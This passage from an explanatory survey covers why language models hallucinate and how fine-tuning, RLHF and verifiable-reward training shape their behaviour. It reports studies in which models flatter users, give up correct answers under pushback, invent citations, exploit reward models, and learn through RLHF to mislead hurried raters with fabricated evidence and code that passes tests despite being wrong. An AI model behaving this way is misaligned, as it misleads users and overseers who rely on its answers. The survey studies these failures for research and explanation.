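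The theorem assumes that each answer is random and unrelated to the others. This is roughly true of birthdays but not of native languages, which a model can often infer from a person's nationality. The theorem also explains why models rarely get country capitals wrong, since the training text repeats them constantly. The errors it describes come from both the objective, which trains the model to continue as the text would, and the data, which lack the fact.

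### What right-or-wrong grading rewards

Later training could teach a model to admit ignorance, but most tests give it no credit for doing so. If a correct answer earns 1 point and anything else earns 0, a guess with a 10% chance of being right earns 0.1 on average and "I don't know" earns nothing. Suppose instead that a wrong answer costs $L$ points. A guess with a chance $p$ of being right then earns $p - (1-p)L$ on average:

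| Chance of being right | No penalty | Penalty of 1 | Penalty of 3 | Penalty of 9 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 0.1 | −0.8 | −2.6 | −8.0 |
| 60% | 0.6 | 0.2 | −0.6 | −3.0 |
| 80% | 0.8 | 0.6 | 0.2 | −1.0 |
| 95% | 0.95 | 0.9 | 0.8 | 0.5 |

Guessing raises the expected score when $p$ is above $L/(1+L)$, which is 50%, 75% and 90% for the three penalties. (The 2025 paper prints a penalty of 2 for the 75% threshold, but its formula gives 3.) Nine of the ten widely used benchmarks that Kalai and colleagues examined graded answers as right or wrong, with no credit for abstaining. Developers use these scores to choose between models and training methods, so a method that makes a model more cautious appears to make it worse.

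Kalai, Nachum and colleagues (2026) showed this in *Evaluating large language models for accuracy incentivizes hallucinations*, a later version of the work for *Nature*. They used SimpleQA, a set of 4,326 factual questions, and had each of four models answer every question twice, compare its two answers, and abstain if they disagreed. The shares of wrong answers below are calculated from the published scores.

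| Model | Correct, before and after | Wrong, before and after |
|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3 Pro | 71% → 61% | 28% → 9% |
| GPT-5 | 49% → 42% | 44% → 14% |
| Grok 4 | 49% → 36% | 47% → 15% |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 37% → 34% | 30% → 20% |

The double check removed about two thirds of the wrong answers for three of the four models, but every model's accuracy fell. The proposed remedy is to state the scoring rule in the question, so that a model can take the penalty for a wrong answer into account when deciding whether to guess. This helped, but with a stated penalty of 3 or 9 and no double check, all four models still scored below zero, which is worse than declining every question.

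The experiment is good evidence that accuracy scores discourage a useful fix, but it doesn't show that those scores caused the hallucinations. Most of the team worked at OpenAI, whose summary, *Why language models hallucinate*, says only that evaluations encourage guessing. Testing the cause requires changing the training reward. *Rewarding Intellectual Humility Learning When Not To Answer In Large Language Models* (2026) describes reinforcement learning on maths problems that also gave some credit for "I don't know". A moderate credit substantially reduced wrong answers without a severe loss of performance, particularly in larger models. So the incentive does affect how often a model guesses, at least in mathematics.

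### Incentives or design

Ackermann and Emanuilov (2025), in *Incentives or Ontology?*, argue that language models give false answers because of how the network is designed, rather than because of the incentives in training. In their account, a transformer, the type of network behind most language models, always has to produce a next token, and its probabilities reflect which words occur together, not the state of the world. Where the training text has little on a subject, the network produces something plausible. They claim that it has no internal signal for what it doesn't know, so no reward can teach it when to abstain. In their tests, an external program that checked each claim against a store of facts, and blocked those it couldn't confirm, prevented all false answers.

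Much of Ackermann and Emanuilov's argument agrees with Kalai and colleagues, whose bound also traces the errors to fitting text. But Ackermann and Emanuilov seem to overstate the limits of later training. "I don't know" is a sequence of tokens like any other, and training can make it more likely. Whether training can do this on the right questions depends on whether the network's internal numbers contain some information about which answers are wrong, and that needs to be tested. The success of an external checker doesn't rule out training as another remedy.

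Some researchers go further and claim to have proved mathematically that hallucination is inevitable. Mohsin, Umer and colleagues (2025), in *On the Fundamental Limits of LLMs at Scale*, list all possible models and all possible questions, then define the "true" answer to question $i$ as something other than model $i$'s answer, so every model gets at least one question wrong. But these "true" answers are defined only to contradict the models, so the proof doesn't show that models must make errors about birthdays or court cases. Their extension to infinitely many errors per model also fails as printed, because it assigns question $k$ to model $k \bmod (k+1)$, which is always $k$, so each model still gets only one question. A different assignment would repair it. Kalai and colleagues counter the broader claim that hallucination is inevitable with the example of a program that answers a fixed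 list of questions from a database and responds "I don't know" to everything else.

### Facts that a model has but does not use

Both sides mostly discuss facts that a model lacks, but a model can also give a false answer when it has the facts. Hu, Tong and colleagues (2026) found this in *Understanding Why Language Models Hallucinate*, using 2,925 questions about pairs of similar scientists. Each question gives a description that fits both people, plus one fact that rules one of them out. For example, a physicist who did not formulate special relativity could be Enrico Fermi but not Albert Einstein. The models had no web search. The team also asked each model separately about the deciding fact for each scientist, to check whether it knew both.

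| Model | Errors with less / more reasoning | Share of those errors where it knew both facts |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 23.9% / 6.2% | 61% / 36% |
| DeepSeek V3.2 | 37.2% / 10.6% | 55% / 45% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 2.5% / 3.1% | 78% / 80% |
| GPT-5.2 | 11.8% / 10.3% | 58% / 53% |

In six of the eight settings, more than half the errors came from models that had answered both separate questions correctly. When the team put the scientists' profiles in the prompt, six settings made no errors at all and the worst had an error rate of 3.4%. The models could evidently compare two profiles but often failed to recall the deciding fact when it mattered. (Gemini helped write the questions, so its low error rate may not be a fair comparison.)

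This design distinguishes knowledge a model lacks from knowledge it has but doesn't use, which Kalai and colleagues' theorem does not. The results are weaker evidence for Hu and colleagues' own explanation, that associations common in the training text outweigh the evidence in the prompt. The basic form of their mathematical model assumes that the prompt doesn't shift the balance between the two candidates, so the more common association wins by assumption. They also had no access to the training text. The models made fewer errors when the wrong scientist was the more famous one (17.4% against 34.2% for Claude with less reasoning), which contradicts the simplest version of the idea. Hu and colleagues suggest that the bias comes from particular links, such as one between a person and a prize, but they did not measure how common those links were. They also couldn't compare guessing with abstaining,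 because every question asked for one of two names.

### Fake citations

In *Are Fake Citations a Form of Reward Hacking?*, Naboulsi (2026) tried to determine whether models invent sources because they lack the ability to avoid it or because training gives them an incentive to do it. Fake citations would be an example of reward hacking, also called specification gaming, if graders like answers with sources but don't check them. Naboulsi registered predictions before running any model, then put 900 questions on law, medicine and other sciences to twelve open models from three families. Each family included a base model and three later stages of its training. The figures are the estimated shares of answers with at least one invented citation.

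| | Plain question | Question that asks for citations |
|---|---|---|
| Base models | 9.0% | 0.8% |
| After later training | 34.2% | 73.7% |

The later models' figure was about 45% when the request was for a long answer and didn't mention sources, so length alone does not explain the 73.7%. Base models often did not follow the request and cited nothing, so their low figures don't show that they are reliable. Qwen2.5-72B, a base model that Naboulsi added afterwards, also invented more when asked for citations.

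Naboulsi's main prediction about training, that the later stages would increase invention most for works that exist but are obscure, where the incentive to fabricate would be especially strong, turned out to be wrong. Most of the increase had already appeared after supervised fine-tuning, which imitates example answers and uses no reward, and this weakens an explanation based on reward. Models that have learned to follow instructions may supply the two citations a user asks for, whether or not they can recall any. Naboulsi answers the title question "possibly, but not proven", and says that a proof would need an experiment that changes the reward during training.

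Naboulsi's study provides some evidence against Ackermann and Emanuilov. Naboulsi trained a simple classifier to tell one model's real citations from its invented ones, using the internal numbers of the model, which has 8 billion parameters. On new questions the classifier had an AUC of 0.886, where guessing gives 0.5. A classifier trained on general true and false statements did no better than chance on citations, so the study found no sign of a universal truth signal. Still, the model contained information that a training method could perhaps use to discourage invented citations.

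### The reversal curse

A model can also learn a fact in one direction and be unable to recall it in the other. In *The Reversal Curse* (2024), Berglund, Tong and colleagues fine-tuned GPT-3 on invented facts such as "The composer of *Abyssal Melodies* is Uriah Hawthorne". The model was right 96.7% of the time when given the description and asked for the name, as in training, but only 0.1% of the time when given the name and asked for the description. In a test on real celebrities, GPT-4 named the celebrity's parent in 79% of cases, but named the celebrity when given the parent in only 33%.

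This failure is unsurprising given the training loss. Training on "Tom Cruise's mother is Mary Lee Pfeiffer" raises the probability of her name after his but not of his name after hers, and a network can store the first association without the second. Both the objective and the data contribute to the problem, because it would disappear for any fact that the text states in both orders. The celebrity test is less controlled than the test on invented facts, since web pages mention famous children and their parents unequally and to an unknown degree.

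Lampinen, Engelcke and colleagues (2025) point out in *Latent learning* that models readily reverse a statement that is in the prompt, so the error isn't a failure of logic either. It arises only when the statement was in the training data and the model has to rely on its parameters.

### Latent learning

Lampinen and colleagues treat the reversal curse as one case of a wider weakness in latent learning, which means picking up information that is useless for the current task but may help with another one. Rats showed latent learning in maze experiments. Those that were neither hungry nor thirsty ignored the food and water they came across, but went straight to the right place when they later needed food or water.

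Lampinen and colleagues claim that training a model to use information for one task generally doesn't enable it to use that information later for another task, unless the information is in the prompt. For example, a model trained on "Plato taught Aristotle" with the question "Who did Plato teach?" may be unable to answer "Who taught Aristotle?", even if it has learned from other examples how to answer such questions. An agent that has learned a route to one object has the same problem if it later has to find another object it passed on the way.

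This fits the behaviour of the Othello and orbit networks, which represented whatever affected their predictions and often little else. But this is only a tendency. Lampinen and colleagues cite experiments in which language models combined facts from separate training documents, though usually with low accuracy.

One remedy is to add the reversed or rephrased facts to the training data, but this requires guessing in advance which questions will come up. Lampinen and colleagues instead stored past training examples and put the relevant one back into the prompt at test time, which improved performance on many of the tasks the models had failed. They used an "oracle" that always found the relevant example, so the results show what perfect retrieval could achieve. To learn to use retrieved examples, the models also needed training examples in which earlier information helped with a later part.

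The training objective determines what the parameters store, but models lack a memory for whole experiences because of their architecture. Current chatbots partly compensate for this with web search. On the scientist questions, GPT-5.2's error rate fell from over 10% to zero when the prompt included both profiles, which suggests how much search can help.

### Probable and improbable answers

Next-token training also affects tasks whose answer doesn't depend on any stored fact. In *Embers of Autoregression*, McCoy, Yao and colleagues (2023) asked GPT-4 to decode sentences in which every letter had moved a fixed number of places along the alphabet. The same procedure decodes any sentence, so a program that followed it would do equally well on all of them. GPT-4 decoded 51% of the sentences correctly when the answer was likely English text, but only 13% when it was unlikely.

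A model that has learned how often sentences occur will use this when its decoding is uncertain:

$$p(\text{answer} \mid \text{code}) \propto p(\text{code} \mid \text{answer}) \; p(\text{answer})$$

Suppose a model's reading of the letters favours the right word over a similar one by 10 to 1. If the words are equally common, the right one gets 91% of the probability. If the wrong word is 100 times as common, the right one gets only 9%. Favouring common words is sensible when predicting ordinary text, but it causes errors when the task requires following the letters exactly. The training objective and the word frequencies in the data create this bias, which matters most where the network can't carry out the procedure reliably.

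Reasoning before the answer reduces the effect but does not remove it. In a 2024 follow-up, McCoy and colleagues found that OpenAI's o1, an early reasoning model, was 92% accurate on the most probable sentences and 47% accurate on the least probable.

Hu and colleagues' second test shows a similar effect in newer models. One of their examples asks whether to walk or drive to a car wash 50 metres away. Many models recommend walking, which is usually right for 50 metres, but the car has to be there to be washed. On 500 everyday choices of this kind, the error rate was 3.6% for Gemini, 8.8% for GPT, 16.2% for Claude and 36.4% for DeepSeek's chat model. The prompts contain all the necessary information, so missing knowledge probably doesn't explain the errors. Word associations may not be the whole cause, though, because some of the questions are also quite hard to interpret.

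### Training on correct prefixes

During pretraining, the model predicts each token from the true earlier tokens, never from its own output. A known drawback is that mistakes can compound when the model generates text. Bachmann and Nagarajan (2024), in *The Pitfalls of Next-Token Prediction*, found a different problem, in which the model fails to learn the first step.

The task uses a star-shaped graph, with several arms leading out from a centre. The input lists the connections in random order and names the centre and a goal at the end of one arm. The model has to write the path from the centre to the goal. The only hard decision is which arm to enter, and tracing the path back from the goal gives the answer.

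When the model trains on correct prefixes, it can find each point after the first on the correct arm by looking up which connection leaves the previous point. It learns this lookup quickly and then gets no further signal from those tokens. After that, it could learn to plan only from the first step, and tracing back part of an arm doesn't help with that step, much as knowing some of the digits doesn't help in Nim.

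With five arms and four steps to the goal, such a model gets the first step right 20% of the time and every later step right when given the correct prefix. Its average accuracy per token is 80% and its average loss is 0.4, but it gets only 20% of paths right when it generates them itself. Bachmann and Nagarajan observed this failure in both a transformer and Mamba, a different type of network, so the architecture is not the main cause. More data of the same kind would not obviously help, because the model can use the same lookup on every example.

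Changing the training targets helps. If the model is trained to write the path backwards from the goal, it learns the task, because every step is a simple lookup. Training it to predict several future tokens without showing it the correct ones in between also worked in some cases. A reasoning model could in principle get the same benefit by tracing the path back from the goal before it writes its answer, but ordinary text rarely includes such steps, so the model may need later training to do this reliably.

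## Training on demonstrations and human ratings, 2022 to 2025

A base model continues its prompt with likely text, which is often not what the user wants. Given "What causes tides?", it may write more questions, because such questions often appear in quizzes on the web. From 2022, developers turned base models into assistants by training them on example answers and then on people's ratings of the models' own answers. OpenAI used this method for ChatGPT, released in November 2022.

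### The three steps of InstructGPT

Ouyang, Wu and colleagues (2022), in *Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback*, describe how OpenAI turned GPT-3 into a model called InstructGPT, with the help of about 40 contractors:

1. The contractors wrote good answers to prompts, some from OpenAI's customers and some that they had written themselves. The team fine-tuned GPT-3 on these demonstrations, which covered about 13,000 prompts.
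2. For 33,000 prompts, the contractors ranked between four and nine answers from the model. The team trained a second network, the reward model, to predict which of two answers a rater would prefer.
3. The model wrote answers to 31,000 prompts, the reward model scored them, and RL made high-scoring answers more likely.

Ranking answers takes less work than writing them, and nine ranked answers yield 36 comparisons. Steps 2 and 3 also use the model's own answers, so they can correct mistakes that never occur in the demonstrations.

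The reward model gives each answer $y$ to a prompt $x$ a single score, $r(x,y)$. The Bradley–Terry formula turns two scores into the probability that a rater prefers answer $a$ to answer $b$:

$$P(a \succ b) = \frac{e^{r(x,a)}}{e^{r(x,a)} + e^{r(x,b)}} = \sigma\big(r(x,a) - r(x,b)\big)$$

where $\sigma$ is the logistic function. Equal scores give 50%, a lead of 1 gives 73% and a lead of 3 gives 95%. (Elo ratings use the same formula on a different scale.) Training uses cross-entropy, with the rater's choice as the label. The reward model can't be very accurate, because people disagree. InstructGPT's raters agreed with each other about 73% of the time, and the reward models predicted their choices about 72% of the time.

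In step 3, the model earns the score minus a penalty for drifting away from the fine-tuned model $\pi_{\text{SFT}}$:

$$J(\theta) = \mathbb{E}\left[r(x,y) - \beta \log \frac{\pi_\theta(y \mid x)}{\pi_{\text{SFT}}(y \mid x)}\right]$$

The average of the logarithm is the KL divergence, a measure of how far the new model's probabilities are from the old ones, and $\beta$ sets the strength of the penalty. If training could find the exact optimum, the result would be

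$$\pi^*(y \mid x) \propto \pi_{\text{SFT}}(y \mid x)\, e^{r(x,y)/\beta}$$

Suppose that 60% of raters prefer answer A to answer B. By the Bradley–Terry formula, A's score is then higher by $\log 1.5$, and training multiplies the odds of A against B by $1.5^{1/\beta}$. If the model starts by giving A 20% of the time and B 80%, it ends up giving A 27% of the time with $\beta = 1$, but about 94% of the time with $\beta = 0.1$. A weak penalty can therefore turn a modest preference among raters into almost uniform behaviour. (Direct preference optimization, or DPO, is a later method that works the formula backwards to train the model on the comparisons directly, without a separate reward model.)

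Raters preferred answers from a version of InstructGPT with 1.3 billion parameters to those from the original GPT-3 with 175 billion. When both models had 175 billion parameters, raters preferred InstructGPT's answers 85% of the time, or 71% of the time when GPT-3's prompt included worked examples. On tasks such as summarization, where an answer should contain only information from the prompt, 21% of InstructGPT's answers included made-up information, compared with 41% of GPT-3's.

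Raters preferred the small model because GPT-3 often failed to do what the prompt asked, not because the small model contained more knowledge. More than half of the prompts, which came from customers, asked for open-ended writing or ideas. On a test of truthfulness, the small model did slightly worse than a GPT-3 of its own size. The training also lowered scores on some public tests of reading and translation, a drop that Ouyang and colleagues call an alignment tax. Mixing some pretraining updates into the RL stage removed much of the drop.

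### Form or knowledge

A little extra training may have such a large effect because it mostly teaches the model how to present what it already knows. Zhou, Liu and colleagues (2023) call this the Superficial Alignment Hypothesis in *LIMA*. They propose that a model learns almost all its knowledge and abilities in pretraining, and that later training teaches it which format to use with users.

"LIMA: Less Is More for Alignment" describes LIMA, a model with 65 billion parameters that researchers fine-tuned on only 1,000 examples, without RL. They took 750 of the examples from websites such as Stack Exchange and wikiHow and wrote most of the rest themselves. On 300 test prompts, raters found LIMA's answer as good as GPT-4's or better 43% of the time. LIMA also did better than a model of the same size fine-tuned on 52,000 examples. The 1,000 examples contained no conversations, but LIMA could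 still hold one, and adding 30 conversations to the training data made it much better at this.

This is good evidence that a few examples can bring out abilities a base model already has, but weaker evidence that later training can't add new ones. Raters still preferred GPT-4 outright in 57% of cases, and a quick comparison of two answers depends partly on style. *Extracting and Understanding the Superficial Knowledge in Alignment* (2025) objects that such results show only that superficial methods work to a certain degree. The hypothesis is also vague. *Operationalising the Superficial Alignment Hypothesis via Task Complexity* (2026) points out that its supporters make different claims, variously citing the small number of examples, the small number of parameters that need to change, and the success of prompting alone.

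Gekhman, Yona and colleagues (2024), in *Does Fine-Tuning LLMs on New Knowledge Encourage Hallucinations?*, tested what happens when fine-tuning does contain new facts. They asked Google's PaLM 2-S base model factual questions many times and classified a fact as unknown if the model never gave the right answer. Then they fine-tuned copies of the model on different kinds of facts and tested them on other questions. The table compares results at the best point in training, after 5 to 10 passes through the data, with results after 50 passes.

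| Facts used for fine-tuning | Accuracy on all test questions | Accuracy on questions the base model reliably got right |
|---|---|---|
| Reliably known | 40.5% → 40.0% | 98.7% → 98.4% |
| Sometimes recalled | 43.6% → 43.2% | 98.4% → 97.5% |
| Unknown | 37.5% → 25.8% | 95.6% → 55.8% |

The model learned unknown facts much more slowly than known ones, and learning them made its other answers less accurate. By the end of training, the copy trained on unknown facts wrongly answered nearly half the questions that the base model had reliably answered correctly. When the training data mixed known and unknown facts, accuracy fell roughly in proportion to the number of unknown facts the model had learned.

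A plausible explanation is that these examples reward the model for giving answers its parameters don't support, and the habit spreads to other questions. *Understanding New-Knowledge-Induced Factual Hallucinations in LLMs* (2025) cites a related finding that names a model has just learned become more likely even in irrelevant contexts. Stopping early or removing the unknown facts avoided most of the damage. The experiment covers only one model and short factual questions, but it supports one half of the hypothesis, that fine-tuning is a poor way to add facts. It contradicts the idea that fine-tuning affects only form, since fine-tuning can also change how reliably a model uses the facts it has. Naboulsi's finding that invented citations rise sharply after SFT is consistent with this.

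### Over-optimization

A reward model is only an estimate of what raters want. RL searches for answers that the reward model scores highly, which include both good answers and answers it overrates. As training moves the model being trained away from its starting point, that model also produces answers unlike those the raters compared, and the reward model is least reliable on such answers. This is an example of Goodhart's law, the principle that a measure stops being a good one when it becomes a target.

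Gao, Schulman and Hilton (2022), in *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization*, measured the effect. Human ratings would have cost too much, so they let a reward model with 6 billion parameters stand in for people and called its score the true reward. They trained smaller reward models on its choices, used these for RL, and tracked the true reward. With $d$ as the square root of the KL divergence from the starting model, the true reward closely followed

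$$R(d) = d\,(\alpha - \beta \log d)$$

Here $\alpha$ and $\beta$ are fitted constants, and this $\beta$ has nothing to do with the penalty above. The slope is

$$R'(d) = \alpha - \beta \log d - \beta$$

which is zero when $\log d = \alpha/\beta - 1$, so the peak is at

$$d^* = e^{\alpha/\beta - 1}, \qquad R(d^*) = \beta\, d^*$$

Beyond the peak, the true reward falls even as the reward model's score keeps rising. The true reward returns to its starting value when $\log d = \alpha/\beta$, which is at $e$ (about 2.7) times the peak distance. Past that distance, the model is worse than it was before RL.

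With invented constants of $\alpha = 1$ and $\beta = 0.4$, the true reward peaks at 1.8 when $d = 4.5$, and the gain is gone by $d = 12.2$. Lowering $\beta$ to 0.3 moves the peak to $d = 10.3$ and raises it to 3.1. Gao and colleagues found that larger reward models had a lower $\beta$ and about the same $\alpha$, so the true reward began to decline later in training. More comparisons also helped, but reward models trained on fewer than about 2,000 did little better than chance. In these experiments the KL penalty stopped the model earlier on the same curve without improving the trade-off.

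The formula's slope is infinite at $d = 0$, so it probably fails when $d$ is small, and the true reward was itself a model's score. But *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization in Direct Alignment Algorithms* (2024) found that the formula also fits DPO, with GPT-4's judgements as the true reward, so removing the separate reward model does not prevent overoptimization. *Revisiting scaling laws for reward optimization* (2026) notes that Gao and colleagues varied the number of comparisons but did not identify an explicit law for it, so a developer cannot use their formula to decide how many to buy.

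This experiment counts the stand-in rater's scores as correct by definition, but real raters can prefer the worse answer. When they do, a larger reward model only reproduces their mistake more accurately.

### Sycophancy

Sycophancy is a model's tendency to tell users what they want to hear. *Towards Understanding Sycophancy in Language Models* (Sharma, Tong and colleagues, 2023) found it in five assistants from Anthropic, OpenAI and Meta. When a user replied "I don't think that's right. Are you sure?", Claude 1.3 wrongly admitted a mistake on 98% of questions. The assistants also praised a poem or an argument more if the user claimed to have written it.

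To find out whether raters encourage sycophancy, Sharma and colleagues analysed 15,000 human comparisons. Agreement with the user's views was one of the best predictors of which answer a rater chose, though no single feature changed the probability by more than about 6 percentage points. They also tested the reward model behind Claude 2 on common misconceptions. It scored a persuasive sycophantic answer above a brief correction 95% of the time. It usually gave a higher score to a correction that came with an explanation, but for the hardest misconceptions it scored the sycophantic answer higher 45% of the time. RL against this reward model had mixed effects on sycophancy, some of which was already present before RL began.

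On 25 April 2025, OpenAI finished releasing an update to GPT-4o, then the main model in ChatGPT, that flattered users and validated their doubts and anger. It began withdrawing the update three days later. OpenAI's early assessment, in *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025), was that several changes in the update had together weakened the main reward signal that had kept sycophancy in check. One of these changes was an added reward based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down clicks, which can favour agreeable answers. Small trials with users had gone well, as one would expect if users like agreeable answers. Some expert testers felt the model was slightly off, but OpenAI had no specific test for sycophancy and released it anyway. It has since promised to add such tests and, in *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*, to give more weight to long-term satisfaction.

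OpenAI changed several things at once, so the episode doesn't show how much the clicks contributed. Yang, Zehr and colleagues (2026) looked for the source more systematically in *Don't Blame The Preferences* by testing three open models of 3 to 8 billion parameters after each stage of training. The table shows averages over the three models, calculated from the published scores.

| Share of answers in which the model | Base | After SFT | After preference training | Final |
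|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gives up a correct answer when the user objects | 68% | 55% | 52% | 52% |
| Sides with the user's stated opinion | 72% | 85% | 89% | 93% |
| Flatters or spares the user in personal advice | 47% | 78% | 79% | 78% |

Preference training raised sycophancy in only four of nine comparisons, by 4.2 points on average. Most of the increase in flattering advice came with SFT, and giving way to objections was most common in the base models. (The base figures are less certain, because the team had to leave out incoherent answers.)

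This means preference training caused little of the sycophancy in these models, but it could cause more in others. All three used DPO or a similar method on fixed comparisons, which is a weaker test than RL on live user clicks. SFT data also often include answers from other models, which may have become sycophantic through training on ratings.

*From Preference Data to Personalization* (Bhattacharjee, Sheynin and colleagues, 2026), a study from Meta, treats agreement as a fault only when the claim calls for correction. In three collections of human comparisons, the preferred answer was more often the more agreeable one, but by only 10.6, 8.6 and 1.5 percentage points, and the margin was often largest where agreement was appropriate. The preference for agreement also depends heavily on who rates the answers and what they are asked to judge. The collections differed most on mistaken moral claims.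 Users of Chatbot Arena, a site where people vote between two models, favoured the more agreeable answer by 23.4 points, while raters in a project designed to collect diverse values slightly favoured the less agreeable one.

Strong optimization can amplify even a small preference, as in the example with 60% of raters. *How RLHF Amplifies Sycophancy* (2026) analyses this amplification and proposes a correction to the reward, though its case for the correction is theoretical. Bhattacharjee and colleagues suggest recruiting more representative raters and rebalancing the comparisons before training. Neither change would address pressure that arises during use. For example, across 14 models, placing a matching profile of the user just before the question raised inappropriate agreement by about 7 points. Yang and colleagues suggest starting earlier, with the choice of data for pretraining and SFT.

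### Persuasive wrong answers

Raters may also want the truth but fail to recognize it. In *Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF*, Wen, Zhong and colleagues (2024) trained a 7-billion-parameter model to answer questions about long passages and argue for its answers. Raters had three minutes to judge each answer and earned a bonus for judging correctly. The researchers knew the right answers, so they could measure correctness separately from the raters' approval.

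RL barely improved correctness, but raters' approval rose by 6.0 or 9.4 percentage points, depending on the reward model. On questions that the model got wrong both before and after RL, the share of answers that raters accepted rose from 41.0% to 65.1% with one reward model and from 46.7% to 70.2% with the other. After RL, the model more often picked out or invented supporting evidence. In a similar programming experiment, it wrote code that was harder to read and that passed the raters' own tests despite being wrong.

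The reward reflected the raters' limits, and RL produced answers that exploited them, though nobody rewarded the model for deception. For programs, the model was rewarded for passing the two simplest tests, chosen to imitate the few simple tests that raters write. The models were small and the raters were hurried, so the effect may differ in size in current assistants. But the mechanism depends on the gap between the task's difficulty and the rater's skill, which grows as models take on harder work. Giving raters more time and better tools would narrow this gap, as would checking correctness directly where possible.

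### Calibration

A model is calibrated if the answers to which it gives a probability of 70% are right 70% of the time. Base models are often close to calibrated, for the reasons behind Kalai and colleagues' bound, and later training tends to make them less so. *The Alignment Paradox* (2026) measured the change on 22,267 factual queries. The average gap between probability and accuracy rose from 0.017 to 0.264 in Mistral-Nemo-12B and from 0.018 to 0.262 in LLaMA-3.1-8B. The base models rarely made an error with high confidence, while the tuned models often gave invented answers a probability of 95% or more.

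Reward can make a model overconfident even with perfect raters. Suppose a calibrated model assigns one answer a 70% probability and another 30%. If it samples from these probabilities, it is right $0.7^2 + 0.3^2 = 58\%$ of the time. If it always gives the first answer, it is right 70% of the time and earns more reward, so RL pushes that answer's probability towards 100%. At 100%, the model is 12 points more accurate but 30 points overconfident. *Calibration as a First-Class Criterion in LLM Evaluation* (2026) describes this combination of better accuracy and worse calibration.

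The reward model can add to the problem. *Large Language Models Are Overconfident in Their Own Responses* (2026) cites evidence that reward models often favour confident answers whether or not they are correct. SFT probably contributes too. Ouyang and colleagues trained on their demonstrations for 16 passes because raters preferred the results, even though the loss on held-out examples got worse after the first pass.

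One remedy is to reward the model for stating its confidence accurately. Suppose the model states a confidence $c$ with its answer and loses $(1-c)^2$ if it is right and $c^2$ if it is wrong. If it has a 70% chance of being right, it loses 0.30 on average by stating 100%, but only 0.21, the minimum, by stating 70%. *CALIBER* (2026) trained models of 7 and 30 billion parameters with rewards for calibrated confidence both before and after reasoning. For the smaller model, it reports the best trade-off among the methods compared.

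Developers can also restore calibration after RL. In *Know When You're Wrong* (2026), another round of SFT on the model's own correct answers reduced the average calibration gap to 0.034, while more RL left it at 0.135. *BaseCal* (2026) uses signals from the base model to correct the tuned model's confidence, without labelled answers. If these methods also work in larger models, the loss of calibration results from what developers chose to reward and is not a permanent effect of later training.

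### Loss of variety

The same concentration of probability can make answers more alike. If 55% of raters prefer one style of poem to another, exact optimization with $\beta = 0.1$ multiplies the odds of the preferred style by about 7, and with no penalty the model would write only that style. This can happen even if no rater wants uniformity, because each rater picks the better of two poems and nobody judges the collection as a whole.

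Researchers dispute how uniform current models are. *Artificial Hivemind* (2025) reported that language models give strikingly similar answers to open-ended requests, and presented this as a long-term threat to human creativity. In its best-known example, it reported that answers to the prompt "Write a metaphor involving time" fell into just two groups. Schaeffer, Miranda and colleagues (2026), in *How Strong Is the Evidence for the Artificial Hivemind?*, re-examined the answers with several methods and did not find the two groups. They also object that the earlier paper used the similarity between answers to unrelated prompts as its baseline, since any two metaphors about time will resemble each other more than a metaphor resembles a recipe. Some excess similarity remained after they allowed for this, and they leave open whether the hivemind is real.

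Models could give similar answers because of human ratings or because they were pretrained on much the same text. Separating these causes requires testing the same model before and after tuning. *Mapping from Meaning* (2025) did this with Llama 2, though on factual questions. The chat version's answers depended more on a question's wording than the base version's did, which suggests that the chat version concentrates its probability on one answer for each wording, while the base version spreads it over several.

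*Artificial Hivemind* concluded that the lack of variety in models' answers has to be fixed through training. But Schaeffer and colleagues found that changing the prompt reliably produced more varied answers, so the model retains at least some of the variety.

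## Reward for checkable answers, 2024 to 2025

A model trained for long enough against a reward model eventually learns to exploit the reward model's mistakes. In mathematics and programming, developers can often avoid this by having a program check the answers. According to Lambert's *Reasoning and Inference-Time Scaling*, the first models to use this kind of training successfully were OpenAI's o1, previewed in September 2024, and DeepSeek-R1, released in January 2025. Both are reasoning models, which write out their working at length before they answer. OpenAI published little about how it trained o1, so most public knowledge of the method comes from DeepSeek.

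### Checking by program

*Tulu 3* (2024) introduced the name reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards (RLVR). For a maths problem, the model puts its final answer in a box, and a short program compares it with the known answer. If the question asks for the sum of all primes below 20, an answer of 77 earns a reward of 1 and any other answer earns 0. For code, the solution is run on a set of tests and usually earns 1 only if it passes them all. Many different solutions can pass. A computer can also check a proof written in a formal language, but ordinary written proofs are hard to check, so DeepSeek left proofs out of R1's training.

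Researchers had tried versions of this idea on language models since 2022, and Lambert, who worked on Tulu 3, calls it almost the textbook definition of RL. He notes signs that it became practical only with the leading models of about 2024, which fits the earlier point about coverage.

The main advantage of checkable answers over a reward model is that training can go on for much longer. *DeepSeek-R1* (DeepSeek-AI, 2025) describes two models. R1-Zero trained for 10,400 updates with rewards based only on rules that a program could apply. R1 also learned from reward models for helpfulness and safety, but DeepSeek used these only in the last 400 updates of R1's final training stage, because longer use could lead to reward hacking. In one run with the helpfulness reward model, the reward kept rising while the trained model's results on programming contests got worse, the pattern Gao and colleagues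 had measured.

A program that checks answers can still reject correct ones or accept wrong ones. DeepSeek had no public tests for thousands of programming contest problems, so it had an earlier model write programs that generated tests. It then discarded any test that a correct solution failed and selected tests that caught wrong solutions.

### How GRPO works

DeepSeek trained both models with Group Relative Policy Optimization (GRPO), which compares a model's attempts at a question with each other:

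1. The model writes a group of $G$ attempts at one question. DeepSeek used 16.
2. The checker gives each attempt $i$ a reward $r_i$.
3. Each attempt gets an advantage, which is its reward minus the group's average, divided by the group's standard deviation:

$$A_i = \frac{r_i - \text{mean}(r_1, \dots, r_G)}{\text{std}(r_1, \dots, r_G)}$$

4. Gradient ascent makes attempts with a positive advantage more likely and the others less likely, by maximizing

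$$J(\theta) = \mathbb{E}\left[\frac{1}{G}\sum_{i=1}^{G} \min\big(\rho_i A_i,\; \text{clip}(\rho_i,\, 1-\varepsilon,\, 1+\varepsilon)\, A_i\big) - \beta D_{\text{KL}}\right]$$

Here $\rho_i$ is the attempt's probability under the current model divided by its probability when the model wrote it. The clipping limits how far one batch of attempts can move the model. With $\varepsilon = 0.2$, for example, training stops reinforcing a good attempt once it has become 20% more likely. The last term penalizes drifting from a reference model, but DeepSeek kept this penalty very weak ($\beta = 0.001$) and replaced the reference with the latest model every 400 updates. R1-Zero could therefore move a long way from its base model.

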